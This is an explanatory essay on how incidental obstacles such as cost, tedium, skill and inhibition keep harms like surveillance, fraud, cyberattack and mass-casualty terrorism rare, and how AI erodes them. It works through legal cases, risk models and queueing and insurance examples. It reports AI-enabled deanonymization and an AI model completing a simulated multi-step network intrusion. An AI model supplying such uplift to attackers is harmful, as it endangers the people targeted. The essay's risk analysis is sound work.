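# Natural frictions that kept rare harms rare, and what AI does to them

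## What natural frictions are

A natural friction is an obstacle that makes a harmful act harder to commit, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. A thief who wants a grand piano has to move several hundred kilograms. Someone curious about a stranger's criminal record may have to visit courthouses in several states. Such difficulties keep many harms rare without help from the law, and people tend to notice them only after a new tool removes them. AI matters here because much of the difficulty is in reading, writing, searching and planning, which AI systems now do quickly and cheaply.

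In *Why Aren't Things Worse?* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler asks why more bad things don't happen. Using cybercrime as his example, he suggests that lack of skill, the difficulty of running a criminal operation, moral restraint, and the chance that investigators will trace the crime keep more people from going into it. He treats these as bottlenecks, borrowing from the Theory of Constraints, a management theory that the tightest point in a process limits its total output. He then asks what would happen if AI made such crimes 20 times easier to get away with, just as companies stop hiring junior developers. He gives no estimate, but he thinks the question is basic to security and finds "virtually no conversation about it".

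The textbook chapter *Control, Rational Choice, and Routine Activities Theory* describes control theories, a family of criminological theories that depart from earlier ones by asking "why not crime?" In computer security, Cormac Herley's paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* starts from a similar puzzle. When Herley wrote, close to two billion people were using the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in a given year. Herley's explanation is economic. Some attacks cost about the same however many people they reach, so criminals send them to everyone. Attacks that take effort for each victim are profitable only against unusually valuable targets, so most users never face one.

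Still, few people outside these specialties ask what keeps a harm rare. When someone decides that a burglary is too much trouble to attempt, there is no victim or police file, and so nothing to investigate. The legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) argues in *Structural Rights in Privacy* that policymakers also have little reason to find out what restrains an unwanted behavior as long as it is restrained well enough.

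### Natural and deliberate friction

Friction is anything that makes an act require more money, time, skill, effort or help, or carry a greater risk of exposure. A bicycle lock is a deliberate friction because someone put it there to prevent theft. A piano's weight also makes theft harder, but it is a natural friction because nobody made the piano heavy for that purpose. An obstacle's origin has no bearing on its strength, so a natural friction can be stronger than a deliberate one.

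Surden draws nearly the same line in legal terms. Following the legal theorist Lawrence Lessig, he counts four things that regulate behavior: law, markets, social norms, and "structure", meaning the physical and technical state of the world. All four work by raising the cost of an act. Structure can be explicit, like a fence or an encryption scheme, or latent. A latent structural constraint is a cost that arises as a by-product of how the world happens to be. Surden's everyday example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to stay private because nobody can see through it from across the street, and so no legislature has needed to forbid looking. (Natural friction is the slightly wider idea, since it also takes in a would-be offender's nerves and the need to find accomplices.)

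When a natural difficulty keeps some behavior rare, society writes no law against it because none is needed. If a technology developed for other reasons then makes the behavior practical, the protection is lost, and no rule forbids the behavior even though nobody decided to allow it. Surden compares this with the repeal of a statute. If a legislature repealed a privacy law, everybody would understand that people had lost a right. When a new technology has the same effect, nobody votes on the loss, and it often goes unnoticed. The comparison also matters politically, because a new law that restores the protection can be presented as continuing an existing right, which is easier to defend than creating a new one.

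A small formula shows how friction and law fit together. On the economic account of crime that Surden cites, a person breaks a law when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Add friction, and the act is worth doing when

*b* > *c* + *p* × *s*

where *b* is the benefit, *c* the cost of carrying out the act, *p* the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, and *s* the size of the penalty. The offender pays *c* on every attempt, caught or not. Suppose an intrusion into someone's privacy is worth $100 to the intruder and takes $500 of labor. Nobody does it, and *p* × *s* can be zero without anyone noticing. If the labor falls to $5, only an expected penalty of more than $95 will hold the line, and there may be no penalty on the books at all.

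The formula also resolves an apparent contradiction in Surden's essay, which describes latent constraints as eroding gradually and also as failing abruptly. The value of *c* can fall for years with little visible effect. Behavior changes when *c* drops far enough to make the act worthwhile, and if the act is worth roughly the same to many people, it becomes worthwhile for all of them at about the same time.

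### Practical obscurity

The best-known natural friction in American law is practical obscurity, the protection that public but scattered information has because gathering it takes work. Surden gives the example of paper court files, public records that for decades contained social security numbers and financial details. Anyone could find these details by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading thousands of pages. Determined investigators could do this, but almost nobody could routinely look up strangers on a whim.

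The US Supreme Court took up the idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). According to the opinion, the FBI held criminal histories, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, asked for the records of four members of the Medico family, whose company a Pennsylvania commission had described as dominated by organized crime. The FBI released the files of three after they had died, but refused to release the fourth, on Charles Medico. The requesters sued in 1979, according to the Reporters Committee's history of the case. They wanted only information that was already public record, and an appeals court agreed with them that a person's privacy interest in such information was minimal at best.

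The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He argued that the information could not have been freely available before, because the government had spent money compiling the files. He also pointed out that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public. The phrase "practical obscurity" came from the government's side of the case. The justices all agreed on the result, and the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), welcomed a rule that exempted FBI rap sheets on private citizens as a category, without weighing individual cases.

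Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, objected to that last part. He imagined a candidate for Congress with a recent conviction for tax fraud, whose record voters would have good reason to see. The objection applies to natural frictions generally. The work of searching paper files held back both stalkers and reporters, and a rule that recreates that difficulty holds back both too.

The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. It turned a natural friction into a deliberate one only for the FBI's files, and did nothing to keep the underlying records scattered. According to a Politico commentary summarized by the First Amendment Coalition, a searchable national database run by the federal courts had weakened the protection by 2011.

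AI has since weakened a kind of obscurity that databases had left mostly intact, that of people who post under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, stripped out names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what was left. The agent named 226 of them correctly, named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. A human investigator might need hours for each. These users had never tried to hide, so the success rate probably overstates how well the method works on people who do. In a harder test using redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, by the researchers' own manual check. Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would also have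 spotted the clues. The expense of such an investigation had protected pseudonymous users, and AI reduced it.

### The kinds of friction

Seven kinds of friction cover most cases.

| Kind | How it keeps a harm rare | What AI can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff, equipment or surveillance cost more than the act is worth | Cuts the bill for mental labor; supplies no cash |
| Time and tedium | The work is easy, but there is too much of it to repeat for every victim | Does most of it, if it happens on a screen |
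| Skill | Few people can write the code or the faultless letter in a foreign language | Supplies much of what people have written down; much less of what they learn by hand |
| Materials | The act needs a physical thing, such as a chemical or a weapon | Can advise on sources; cannot produce the thing |
| Other people's help | Accomplices may refuse, blunder or inform | Replaces helpers who write, translate or program; not those who carry, drive or lend their names |
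| Exposure to detection | Purchases, messages and meetings leave traces | Can reduce contact with people, but may leave records of its own |
| Inhibition or second thoughts | Fear, guilt or delay gives a person the chance to stop | Does not do this for anyone, but can shorten the delay |

Tedium and skill are largely cognitive work, which AI can take over, and so is the thinking and writing that other people contribute. A text-based assistant helps less with tacit knowledge, the part of skill that people learn by practice or from one another and find hard to write down. Materials and money are not cognitive work, though AI makes a project cheaper if its main expense was wages. Exposure and inhibition are not work, so AI affects them only by changing how someone goes about the act.

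Tedium is the easiest friction to underrate, because no single step in a tedious job looks like much of a barrier. Herley's explanation of why most internet users escape harm depends almost entirely on it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that this explanation no longer holds, because attackers can use language models to tailor an attack to each user. Tedium has also limited the search for software flaws. Human attackers have little time, so they look for one obscure bug in a product with millions of users. A model can look for thousands of easy bugs in products that attackers used to ignore because they have only thousands of users each. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues still found some of these attacks too expensive to run widely, but they expected falling prices to change that.

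Some evidence about inhibition and the need for help comes from offenders themselves. A review of research on criminal decision-making from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, lists fear, nerves, worry and even physical sickness among robbers, burglars and shoplifters, some of whom had these feelings on the way to the crime. Partners in crime provided reassurance as well as physical capability. The need for a partner is therefore an obstacle for someone who cannot find one, but a partner, once found, reduces inhibition. Someone who uses AI instead of an accomplice does not have to recruit anyone, but may miss the reassurance. It is hard to tell from this kind of research how often inhibition prevents crime, because it describes people who felt afraid and went ahead anyway.

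### How much friction, and when it carries weight

Frictions also differ in degree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, sets out a scale with seven steps:

- Level 0: automatic. The thing happens by default, or someone requires or subsidizes it.
- Level 1: legal and everywhere, with next to no effort involved.
- Level 2: available, but annoying to get.
- Level 3: against the law or tricky, with some danger of legal trouble or disgrace.
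- Level 4: a serious crime, such as murder, that the authorities work to stop and punish.
- Level 5: something governments would go to almost any length to prevent, such as nuclear terrorism.
- Level 6: physically impossible, like perpetual motion.

The scale combines how hard an act is with how hard society tries to stop it, even though a grave crime may be easy to commit and a legal errand can be maddening. Mowshowitz is aware of this and ranks acts practically, by how easy they are and what happens to a person who tries them. For natural frictions, the scale is mainly useful because it draws attention to level 2. Much of what people could do to one another but don't is at this level, inconvenient but not forbidden. Mowshowitz claims that current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or even 0, and that more capable systems may move acts at higher levels down too.

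He generally thinks friction is bad and that less of it would make life better. The exceptions are frictions he calls load-bearing, where some arrangement depends on the difficulty. A shop can afford a generous returns policy because returning things is a nuisance, so most people who bother have an honest reason. A handwritten note means something because it took time. Applying for a job used to be tiresome enough that employers received few enough applications to read them. When the effort disappears, the arrangement stops working, even if each individual act is as harmless as before.

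One of his predictions was that courts might be overwhelmed by the volume of lawsuits if AI did the filing. By June 2026, Kim (2026) was reporting on that flood in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*. Kim describes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days reading stacks of documents from people without lawyers. Many of them cannot afford one, and others have cases too weak or too small for a lawyer to take. The price of a lawyer had indiscriminately kept both groups out of court.

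For that reason, Surden advises against automatically restoring every cost that a technology removes. He would have policymakers ask which costs the technology reduces, which unwanted acts those costs were preventing, and what else could restrain those acts while leaving the good uses alone. For AI, this means asking which frictions it removes and which of those someone should replace. A removed friction may not need replacing. Some frictions blocked more good than harm. Others were never at the binding step, the one that currently limits how often a harm occurs, so losing them may change very little.

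## How a chain of obstacles keeps a harm rare

The effect of losing one friction depends on which other obstacles remain. Most serious harms take several steps, and a person who fails at any one of them doesn't cause the harm. A harm can therefore be very rare even if no single obstacle is especially hard to overcome.

### The multiplication model

A simple model estimates how often a harm should occur:

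expected harms per year = people × share who want to do it × chance of passing every step

In an invented example, a population of 10 million includes 100 people, or one in 100,000, who are willing to commit a certain harm and each try once a year. The harm takes five steps, and each step stops nine in ten of the people who reach it. If the steps are independent, meaning that a person who passes one is no likelier than anyone else to pass the next, the chance of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The expected number of harms is then 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 a year, or an average of one every thousand years.

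Suppose AI eases two of the steps, so that nine people in ten pass each of them. The expected number becomes 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.081 a year, or about one every twelve years. The pass rate at each of the two steps rises ninefold, so the harm becomes 81 times as frequent. The chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 1% to about 56%.

Risk researchers use more detailed versions of the same formula. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts.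 In seven of the nine, the AI of the time increased the estimated risk. It raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the general finding suggests that AI can change the number of attempts as well as the difficulty of the steps. Anterola and colleagues note that one attacker running automated attacks at machine speed could make far more attempts than any person could.

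In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), the political scientist John Mueller lists 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a working bomb in a target country. If the group has a 50% chance at each barrier, which he considers generous, multiplying those chances gives it less than a one in a million chance of success. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the result is less than one in three billion. Mueller adds that terrorists who did this calculation themselves would probably be discouraged, so a long chain may also reduce the share of people who try.

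His two results also show the main weakness of such calculations. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the odds at each step are one in two or one in three, but over 20 steps that difference changes the answer more than 3,000-fold. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. (The lowest is Mueller's, though his essay gives it as the chance per attempt, and a yearly figure would also need the number of attempts.) They conclude that nobody can attach a meaningful number to this risk, and that models of it are most useful for finding out where experts disagree. The five-step example likewise can't predict how often anything will happen, but it shows which facts the answer depends on.

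### When the same people pass every step

The weakest assumption in the example is that the steps are independent. One trait, such as patience or technical training, often helps with several steps. In the extreme case, the same 10 of the 100 willing people pass every step. Each step on its own would still stop 90 of the 100, but because it would be the same 90 each time, the harm would happen ten times a year instead of once in a thousand years.

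Easing two of the steps then changes nothing. Eighty more people get past those two, and the other three steps stop all of them.

| Invented example: 100 attempts a year, five steps | Harms per year if the steps are independent | Harms per year if the same people pass every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 pass each step | 0.001 | 10 |
| Two steps eased to 9 in 10 | 0.081 | 10 |
| Four steps eased to 9 in 10 | 6.6 | 10 |
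| All five eased to 9 in 10 | 59 | 90 |

Real chains are somewhere between the two columns. We can't tell where from a harm's rarity, since many unrelated obstacles that each stop some people can make a harm just as rare as one scarce skill that stops nearly everyone. When the obstacle is one scarce skill, AI may help with step after step and have no visible effect until it supplies the last part of the skill and the harm becomes common.

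The standard mathematical repair, which Anterola and colleagues use, is to define the chance at each step as the chance for someone who has already passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent. But making one step easier can then change the chances at later steps. In the extreme case above, the first step stops 90 people and the 10 who remain pass everything else. If AI lets 90 people through the first step, only 10 of them pass the second, so its pass rate falls from 100% to 11% although the step is as hard as before. Anterola and colleagues make a similar allowance in their cyber model by assuming that AI draws less skilled people into the most sophisticated attacks and that most of these newcomers fail. For attacks on well-defended organizations through previously unknown software flaws, they assume a success rate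 of 1% for newcomers and 20% for established attackers.

The same work shows how much the product of estimates for each step can differ from a test of the whole chain. For breaking into a company's network, the estimates for the separate phases multiply to about 0.08. But when the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos Preview a simulated corporate attack of 32 steps, it completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, about seven times the product. Anterola and colleagues don't explain the gap. Part of it may arise because the test provides a fixed way into the network, but leaving the entry phase out of the product raises it to only 0.14, so most of the gap remains. A plausible reason is that the phases require similar skills, so a model good enough for the early ones is probably good at the later ones too.

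A step may also have alternatives. Someone who can't break into a network through a flaw in its software may be able to trick an employee into giving up a password. The step fails only if every route fails, so the chance of passing it is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) …

where each *p* is the chance of success by one route. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give 27% for the step. An analyst who considers only one of them will think the harm is better protected than it is.

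### The binding step

If everyone who can pass the hardest step can also pass the others, the hardest step is the binding one, and easing any other does nothing. If the steps are independent, doubling the chance of passing any one of them doubles the harm, but removing a harder step increases the harm more. Removing a step that half of all people pass can at most double the harm, while removing one that only one in a thousand pass can multiply it by a thousand.

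A single hard step also limits how often the harm can happen. If 100 people try each year and only one person in 1,000 can pass that step, the harm can happen at most once a decade on average, even if AI makes every other step effortless. This is true whether or not the steps are independent. The limit rises with the number of attempts, so a tool that doesn't make the hard step any easier can still increase the harm by attracting more people to try.

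A chain of obstacles may keep biological weapons rare. Anterola and colleagues expect that even a lot of help with the informational stages of making one may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical stages stay hard. They think this protection is temporary, because laboratory automation could make the physical stages easier too.

The harm added by losing a friction therefore depends on which frictions remain. Raising the chance of passing each of two independent steps from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 always multiplies the total by 81. That adds 80 harms a year if no other steps follow, but only 0.08 if three more steps at 1 in 10 do. A friction that isn't binding today may still be worth keeping, since it could be the only one left when the binding one goes.

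### Ability and motive

The model also assumes that wanting to do something and being able to do it are independent, since it multiplies the share of people who want to by the chance that they can. Some of the best-known warnings about technology and mass violence are about what happens when this assumption is false, or when ability stops being scarce.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large organizations. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy thought the world was lucky that Theodore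 Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski had the motive and a great deal of ability, but his expertise was in a field that didn't help him kill on a larger scale.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in 2019. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* imagines that physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, but nobody knew in advance that it would. Bostrom argues that people would destroy many cities with such "easy nukes", because any large population includes a few who would do it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would help destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic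 residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and can't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Civilization is protected because hardly any of them have the power to act.

In Bostrom's account, whether a weapon would ruin civilization depends on both how easy it is to make and how much damage a single use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year producing a germ that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

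He also doubts that reducing the number of people with such motives would help much. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is smaller than in the multiplication model, where half as many willing people means half as many harms, because Bostrom is considering whether civilization would be devastated at all. He is very unsure how many willing people that would take. It might be one person, or one in each of several hundred cities. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If that number could be anywhere across three to six powers of ten, a factor of two covers only 5% to 10% of the range. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, has nonetheless proposed shrinking the residual through deradicalization. The case for that is stronger against harms that come one at a time,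 where each would-be offender who changes their mind lowers the expected number of harms.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the argument to AI. He suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, and people like that seldom want to kill strangers. He worries that AI will break this correlation by giving "the disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist.

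Amodei's argument would still be serious if he were wrong about the correlation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a population of 10 million have the training for some attack, and that one person in 100,000 wants to carry it out. If training and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If trained people are ten times less likely than others to want to carry it out, the number is 0.001. If AI then gave everyone the ability, about 100 people would have both the ability and the desire, a 100,000-fold increase. Without the negative correlation, the increase would still be 10,000-fold, so most of it comes from the spread of ability.

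His evidence for it is mostly a description of what a capable attacker would be like. He acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to be evidence against him, but replies that a difficult attack selects for ability, so the people who succeed will look able whatever the wider population of would-be attackers is like. That is correct, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm his view. Confirming it would take information about people who wanted to carry out such an attack and couldn't.

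### Would they choose such methods, and persist?

Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that a violent person won't necessarily use a tool that could help them. A biological attack might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It could take months even with an AI giving instructions, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Amodei also observes that killers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and he knows of no technological change behind the shift.

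Mueller reports something similar about organized groups. Terrorists have historically preferred weapons they understand, and a memo on an al Qaeda laptop seized in 2004 advised members to "make use of that which is available". Choosing the method and sticking with it are steps in the chain. If almost nobody gets past them, the harm stays rare no matter how much technical help AI provides.

Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives change unpredictably, and some ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been willing to spend a long time preparing. He would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when small chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". Mueller cites a similar calculation by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 becomes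 1 in 5,000 over 20 years.

Even when the chances add up, the risk stays small if few enough people start. In the eased version of the five-step example, the chance of at least one harm in a decade was 56%. If only one willing person in 1,000 would choose the method and persist with it, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,200. That would be a minor worry for most crimes but a serious one for an attack that could kill millions. The disagreement is about the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody has measured.

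A decade without a single harm would be only weak evidence that the danger was low, because even at the eased rate of 0.081 a year there is a 44% chance of one. Plots that failed or never got far would be better evidence. They would support Amodei's worry if the people behind them typically gave up a difficult method because they couldn't master it but still wanted to use it, and they would support the objection if those people lost interest or turned to a gun while the difficult method was still within reach. Downes and Hobbs likewise call for more research on how terrorists make decisions and adapt.

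So far the evidence is thin. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports multiple attacks and plots in 2025 in which people used AI for planning, but finds little sign that it improved the results much over older methods. It judges that motivation and organizational capacity still limit who attempts an attack, and rates a near-term rise in attempts as a realistic possibility. These cases show that some violent people will use AI, but not that it will lead them to take up harder methods. A clearer sign of that would be untrained people starting on methods that used to require training and persisting for months, even if they all failed.

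## When more of a harm becomes a different kind of harm

Mowshowitz includes among his principles that a change in friction "can change the activity in kind, not only degree", but he doesn't argue for it separately. It needs an argument, because most increases in a harm are only increases. Twice as many bicycle thefts do roughly twice the damage. A harm changes in kind when something that contained it at the old volume stops working at the new one. This can happen in at least four ways:

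- **Overload:** cases arrive faster than responders can deal with them.
- **Wider reach:** the act becomes worthwhile against people who used not to be worth the trouble, or for offenders who used not to bother.
- **Lost proof:** fakes become so common that people stop relying on a sign they used to trust, such as a familiar voice.
- **Joint loss:** many victims lose at the same time, so they can't insure one another.

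### Overload

In a hypothetical office, one investigator tries to recall stolen payments. She can handle ten reports a day on average, and reports arrive at random. If *r* is the number of arrivals divided by her capacity, the average number of reports in the office, including the one on her desk, is *r*/(1 − *r*).

| Reports per day | *r* | Average number in the office | Average time to finish one | Share that take over a day |
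|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 4 | Half a day | 14% |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 19 | 2 days | 61% |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 99 | 10 days | 90% |
| 10 or more | 1 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Suppose the bank can recall a payment only within a day of the report. At eight reports a day, about one victim a day loses the money because the investigator was too slow. At 9.5 a day, almost six do. Reports have risen by 19%, but these losses have risen more than fivefold. An investigator who is busy 80% of the time has time to clear a burst of reports, but one who is busy 95% of the time is still working through the last burst when the next arrives.

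The formula assumes one worker, who takes cases in order of arrival, and victims who never give up. Real offices put urgent cases first, and some victims stop reporting when nobody answers. Those missing reports keep the queue short, so an office with a modest backlog can still be seriously overloaded.

Overload occurs only when volume comes close to capacity and capacity grows more slowly than volume. If AI doubled both the number of reports and the investigator's speed, *r* would stay the same and the average wait would halve. The danger is greatest when AI helps the people sending cases more than the people receiving them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes "flooding", in which the volume of synthetic material overwhelms moderators and journalists. The material doesn't have to fool anyone, because checking even a bad fake takes time. The courts Kim described, which face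 a flood of AI-written lawsuits, are also vulnerable because governments appoint new judges slowly.

### Wider reach: the case of police tracking

A fall in cost changes who suffers a harm if many possible targets were previously not quite worth the expense. In fraud, whether a target is worth it depends on how much the criminal can expect to earn from each victim. The best-documented example is police surveillance, which was limited by a department's budget.

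Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it would cost the FBI to follow one suspect around the clock. They put an agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed that covertly following someone takes five agents, so that one is in position whichever way the suspect turns.

| Method | Per hour, over 1 day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
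|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper, a radio transmitter that police used in the 1980s, saved less than two-thirds of the cost of tailing someone with five cars, because two agents still had to drive within a few miles of it. A GPS device takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, and has a monthly fee of about $40. After that, another hour of tracking costs almost nothing. Four weeks of GPS tracking cost 1/770 as much as a five-car tail over the same period.

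When the Supreme Court ruled on GPS tracking in 2012, the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use. Following that many people in person would have required 15,000 agents on duty at once, as Bankston and Soltani point out, and the FBI had 13,785 in total. Keeping 15,000 on duty around the clock would have taken about 50,000 agents, if each worked the 50-hour week that Bankston and Soltani assume when calculating pay.

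That ruling, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012), concerned Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. Agents had a warrant to put a GPS device on his wife's Jeep within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and tracked the car for four weeks. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Five of them, led by Justice Scalia, reached that conclusion because the agents had physically interfered with the car.

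Justice Alito, writing for himself and three other justices, objected to the length of the tracking and thought the physical contact trivial. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant watching would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that. People therefore reasonably expected that the police would not, and mostly could not, record their every trip. Justice Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She added that limited resources and community hostility ordinarily check police abuse, and that cheap, secret monitoring escapes both.

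Scalia replied that the Court had never treated watching someone in public as a search, so even a large team following Jones for four weeks would apparently have been lawful. It was hard to see why doing the same thing cheaply should be unlawful. He also asked whether, if four weeks was too long for a drug conspiracy, two days would be too long for a dealer in stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist.

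The reply to his first point is that expense had forced the police to choose whom to follow. A department that can afford to follow only a few people needs a reason for picking them, but one that can follow everyone can collect first and look for a reason later. The Court relied on much the same idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone records that police investigating a string of robberies had obtained without a warrant. The country then had 396 million cell phone accounts for 326 million people. A carrier's records covered all its customers, suspected or not, and went back in time, so the police no longer had to decide in advance whom to follow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

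Scalia's question about the line remained open until the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The police had asked Google which phones were near a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery, and the government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The majority disagreed and refused to set any minimum. It was concerned that officials could choose any few hours from a record of nearly everything a phone's owner did. On this view, the change in kind happened once a searchable record of everybody existed, so even a short look at it is a search. Alito dissented, though his opinion in *Jones* had begun this line of reasoning.

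These cases are evidence of how American judges understand the difference, but they don't measure any resulting injury. The evidence that law enforcement uses cheap tracking is better. According to the *Chatrie* opinion, Google received its first warrant of this type in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Bankston and Soltani propose as a rule of thumb that if a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They admit the number is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that a ratio doesn't show whether the cost has fallen past the point where behavior changes. A fall from $184,800 to $18,480 might still leave tracking limited to major cases, while a smaller proportional fall could extend it to everyone if it crossed that point.

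The rule also compares each technique only with the one before it. Three new techniques, each costing a fifth as much as the last, would all pass, although the third would cost 1/125 as much as the original. *Privacy Nicks*, by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, argues that privacy law has this weakness generally, because it addresses sudden, large intrusions but not small ones, such as doorbell cameras. As people get used to the small ones, they expect less privacy, and the legal standard falls because it is based on what people expect. Any test for a change in kind therefore needs a fixed starting point.

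The cost estimates leave out the time needed to read the data, and in Jones's case the device produced more than 2,000 pages. That reading was also a natural friction. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes how Flock Safety removes much of it. The company's system scans 20 billion vehicles a month, uses AI to find matches and alerts officers within seconds.

### Lost proof

Many institutions accept a document or a voice as proof because faking it used to be difficult. Ferrara argues that AI undermines this practice by making convincing fakes cheap and abundant. Documents and voices can then stop working as proof even if most of them are still real.

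Suppose a company receives payment instructions by phone. It loses an average of $1,000 each time it believes a fake call. Calling back to check always exposes a fake and costs $2 in staff time, so checking is worthwhile once more than one call in 500 is fake. At one in 1,000, the company does better to trust every call and lose an average of $1 per call. At one in 100, trusting every call would cost an average of $10 per call, so the company checks them all, and 99% of the checks are on honest callers. Ferrara calls this kind of burden an "epistemic tax".

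In this example, fakes became ten times as common but the company's cost only doubled, because it had another cheap way to check. A practice collapses, with serious consequences, when fakes are common enough to make trust unwise and there is no affordable substitute. A court trying to authenticate an old recording, for instance, may have nobody to call to confirm it. Genuine evidence also loses force, since a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as a fake.

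Successful fakes are easier to find than practices that have ended. Ferrara describes a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which an employee made large transfers after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues. That fraud worked because the employee still trusted video. Applying for jobs through public portals may be closer to ending. Mowshowitz claims that it is already useless in software, though he offers no figures.

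### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works because misfortunes usually happen to different people at different times. Take 10,000 households, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000 to fraud. If the losses are independent, about 100 households lose money each year, and the number rarely exceeds 130. An insurer with $1.3 million available can pay all the claims in nearly every year.

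Now suppose all the households depend on the same software, and once a century, on average, somebody exploits a flaw in it to rob them all. Each household still has a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000. But the insurer gets no claims in most years and then $100 million of them at once, and its $1.3 million covers only 1.3% of that. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of fire insurers in this way.

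A group of firms can suffer a joint loss without any increase in the average yearly loss. A joint loss must have a common cause and exceed the reserves that anyone outside the group can provide. AI could supply the common cause by letting one attacker exploit a shared weakness everywhere before anyone repairs it. It could also become the shared weakness itself if many firms rely on the same model.

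### Why spam did not ruin email

People kept using email even though it made sending a message to a million strangers almost free, which the reasoning so far suggests might have destroyed it. The first well-known bulk advertisement went to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, in 1978. By the end of the 2000s, security companies estimated that more than four-fifths of all email was spam, but most users saw only a little of it.

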